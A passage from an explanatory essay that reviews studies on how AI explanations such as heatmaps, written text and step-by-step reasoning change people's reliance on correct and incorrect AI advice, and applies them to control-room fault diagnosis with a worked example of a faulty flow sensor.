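| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

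The factory workers followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless products) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. They were no slower, at about five seconds per image.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason. With heatmaps they followed more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, which improved their accuracy because most of the advice was correct. The gap between how often they followed correct and incorrect advice hardly changed. If only accuracy had been reported, the two results would have looked alike, even though the radiologists had become slightly worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

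The difference probably comes from what people could see in the highlighted area. A factory worker could compare it with the picture of the faultless product and see whether a component was missing. A shadow on a lung is more ambiguous, so looking at it again may not settle whether it is a lesion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports a smaller gain on another visual task, where explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a plain AI prediction.

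An attribution table for a plant also gives an operator somewhere to look, but the check is less useful. An operator who checks the top row of the cooling table will find that the reactor is hot. This confirms only a symptom, but the operator may think it confirms the diagnosis. A heatmap would have the same weakness if a missing component on one circuit board made a different board look faulty.

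The table might work more like the factory heatmap when the fault is in a sensor. Operators can see a jump to an impossible value in that sensor's own trend, so the table's top row can lead them straight to the fault.

### Prose and wrong advice

Written explanations can increase reliance even without persuasive language. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 320 lay people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. They saw an AI prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The AI's predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time.

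Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation (p = 0.03). The persuasive explanation had a similar but weaker effect, and the extremely persuasive one seems to have deterred some people. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. So a control-room designer can't prevent this overreliance just by telling a language model to write in a neutral tone.

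People also took longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation. Timing started only when the full text was on the screen, so the extra time was mostly spent deciding and came on top of the time the text took to appear.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, looked separately at whether an AI's advice was correct and whether its explanation was correct. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a text explanation for 20 and both for 20. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Together, the advice and the ratings gave four kinds of case, with right or wrong advice and an explanation rated high or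 low.

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Confusing | Convincing |
| **Advice is wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |

When the advice was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3% lower than with text and a heatmap together. Text performed worst in misleading cases, where people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. For an operator, a misleading explanation might accurately describe a reactor's high temperature and pressure but attribute them to the wrong equipment.

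Averaged over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. Text also made people more willing to accept correct advice when the explanation was poor, which offset the harm. Participants liked text best and heatmaps least. They judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same in all versions.

Text and heatmap together did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Cases took 43.1 seconds each with both, 42.8 with text alone and 36.0 with no explanation. A comparable display for operators would put the causal text next to the trends it refers to, so they could check whether the temperature rose after the flow fell. It is unclear whether this would reduce over-reliance in a control room, but it would add little reading.

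A study of skin diagnosis found the same pattern among lay people. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), but the figures here come from an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

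| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, they still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects in the table stayed the same, text would give the largest gain until the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Text therefore produces more correct answers unless the AI is often wrong, but that count ignores how serious the errors are, such as missing a melanoma or a runaway reactor.

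Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent text gives people a feeling of understanding and changes what they see. For example, someone who has just read about an "irregular border" may see one in an ambiguous mole. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name skin conditions from a wide range of possibilities. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy with any format, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. However, the doctors named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Switching from one wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer would not have changed the score. The comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more on the same task, is better evidence that expertise reduces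 reliance.

The doctors gained least from the text and most from the prediction alone, although that difference was not significant. Seeing the AI's text before making their own diagnosis also led to a 19-point increase in the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, similar to what the formaldehyde researchers suggested for operators.

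### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A causal chain breaks a diagnosis into steps that a person can examine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that idea in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, giving 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. One group had no AI. The others had a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

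Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more than those given only the diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those given the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was correct.

The reliance figures only partly support this. The table covers cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong.

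| Format | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. Part of the reasoning's advantage arose because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it showed its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still found an advantage for the reasoning, but there was no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

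The cases with wrong diagnoses also differed between formats. Only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the 30.4% depends heavily on those four patients.

When the first item on the list was wrong, these radiologists mostly followed it anyway, so showing control-room operators several possible causes may not keep their minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. A causal text with one alternative might avoid that, but they didn't test one.

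The reasoning averaged 189 words, about four times as long as the text about the tripped pump, so an operator would need roughly 49 seconds to read it.

### A faulty flow sensor reported as a pump trip

Suppose the flow sensor in the cooling example fails and reads low while the water runs normally. The low-flow alarm sounds. The Bayesian network described earlier would favour a sensor fault at this point, by 60% to 40%, but a simpler aid might have no sensor faults in its graph. It would display something like this:

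> **The likely root cause is a tripped cooling-water pump.** The pump stopped, so cooling flow fell. The reactor will heat up and its pressure will rise.

The argument for causal chains is that operators can refute them. If a chain includes the statement that the pump has stopped, an operator who sees the pump running can reject the whole diagnosis without checking anything else. An attribution table contains no such statement, since "cooling flow contributed most" remains true of the model even when the sensor is broken.

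The operator has to pick the right link, however, because some checks give the same result for both faults.

| Check | If the pump tripped | If the flow sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flow reading | Low | Low |
| Temperature after 30 seconds | Usually still normal | Normal |
| Temperature after several minutes | High | Normal |
| Current drawn by the pump motor | None | Normal |

The flow reading is the most obvious thing to check and also the most useless, since it comes from the broken sensor. The temperature is useful only after the reactor has had time to heat up. Suppose a real pump trip raises the temperature alarm within 30 seconds one time in ten, and within several minutes 97.4% of the time. Suppose too that with a faulty sensor something else sets off that alarm 5% of the time over several minutes, and never within the first 30 seconds. Starting from 40% for a pump trip, a silent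 temperature alarm gives

$$\text{After 30 seconds: } \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 1} = 37.5\%$$

$$\text{After several minutes: } \frac{0.4 \times 0.026}{0.4 \times 0.026 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 2\%$$

The same check provides almost no evidence at first but becomes nearly conclusive later. If the plant measures motor current, that reading could answer the question immediately.

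The opposing argument is that a coherent story makes people less inclined to check. This text is particularly likely to have that effect because it accounts for the evidence against it. The normal temperature fits the statement that the reactor *will* heat up. An operator who looks at the low flow and the normal temperature could find both consistent with a pump trip and move on to the next alarm. In the scheme by Kayser and colleagues, a false explanation accompanying wrong advice should help reveal the error, but here it would not do so for an operator whose only view of the flow is the faulty sensor.

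The evidence for the second argument is stronger for lay people and non-specialists, who followed wrong advice more often when it came with text, than for specialists. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about as well with step-by-step reasoning as without it. The evidence for the first argument is mostly indirect. The factory workers caught mistakes when a check took only a glance and gave a clear answer, but their explanation was a heatmap. None of these experiments let people test a causal claim against running equipment.

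The attribution table might do better than the causal text on this fault. It would attribute the entire contribution to one abnormal reading, cooling flow, and none to temperature or pressure. An experienced operator could well suspect the sensor. But a real pump trip produces the same table in its first moments, so the operator would still need to check the pump.

Adding the sentence "If the pump is running, suspect the flow sensor" could make the causal text safer. This contrastive explanation directs the operator to a check that separates the two faults. If the control system already receives the motor current, the software should use it to check whether the pump is running before it identifies the pump as the cause. Only checks that no sensor covers are worth leaving to people, such as sending a field operator to listen to the pump.

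The operator also has to decide what to do before the check is complete. Suppose that ignoring a real pump trip does ten times as much harm as starting the spare pump unnecessarily. The operator should then start the spare whenever the probability of a trip is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 40%, that means starting it even though the diagnosis is probably wrong, while at 2% the operator should leave the pumps alone and call an instrument technician. If an experiment measured only whether diagnoses were right, starting the pump at 40% would count as over-reliance.
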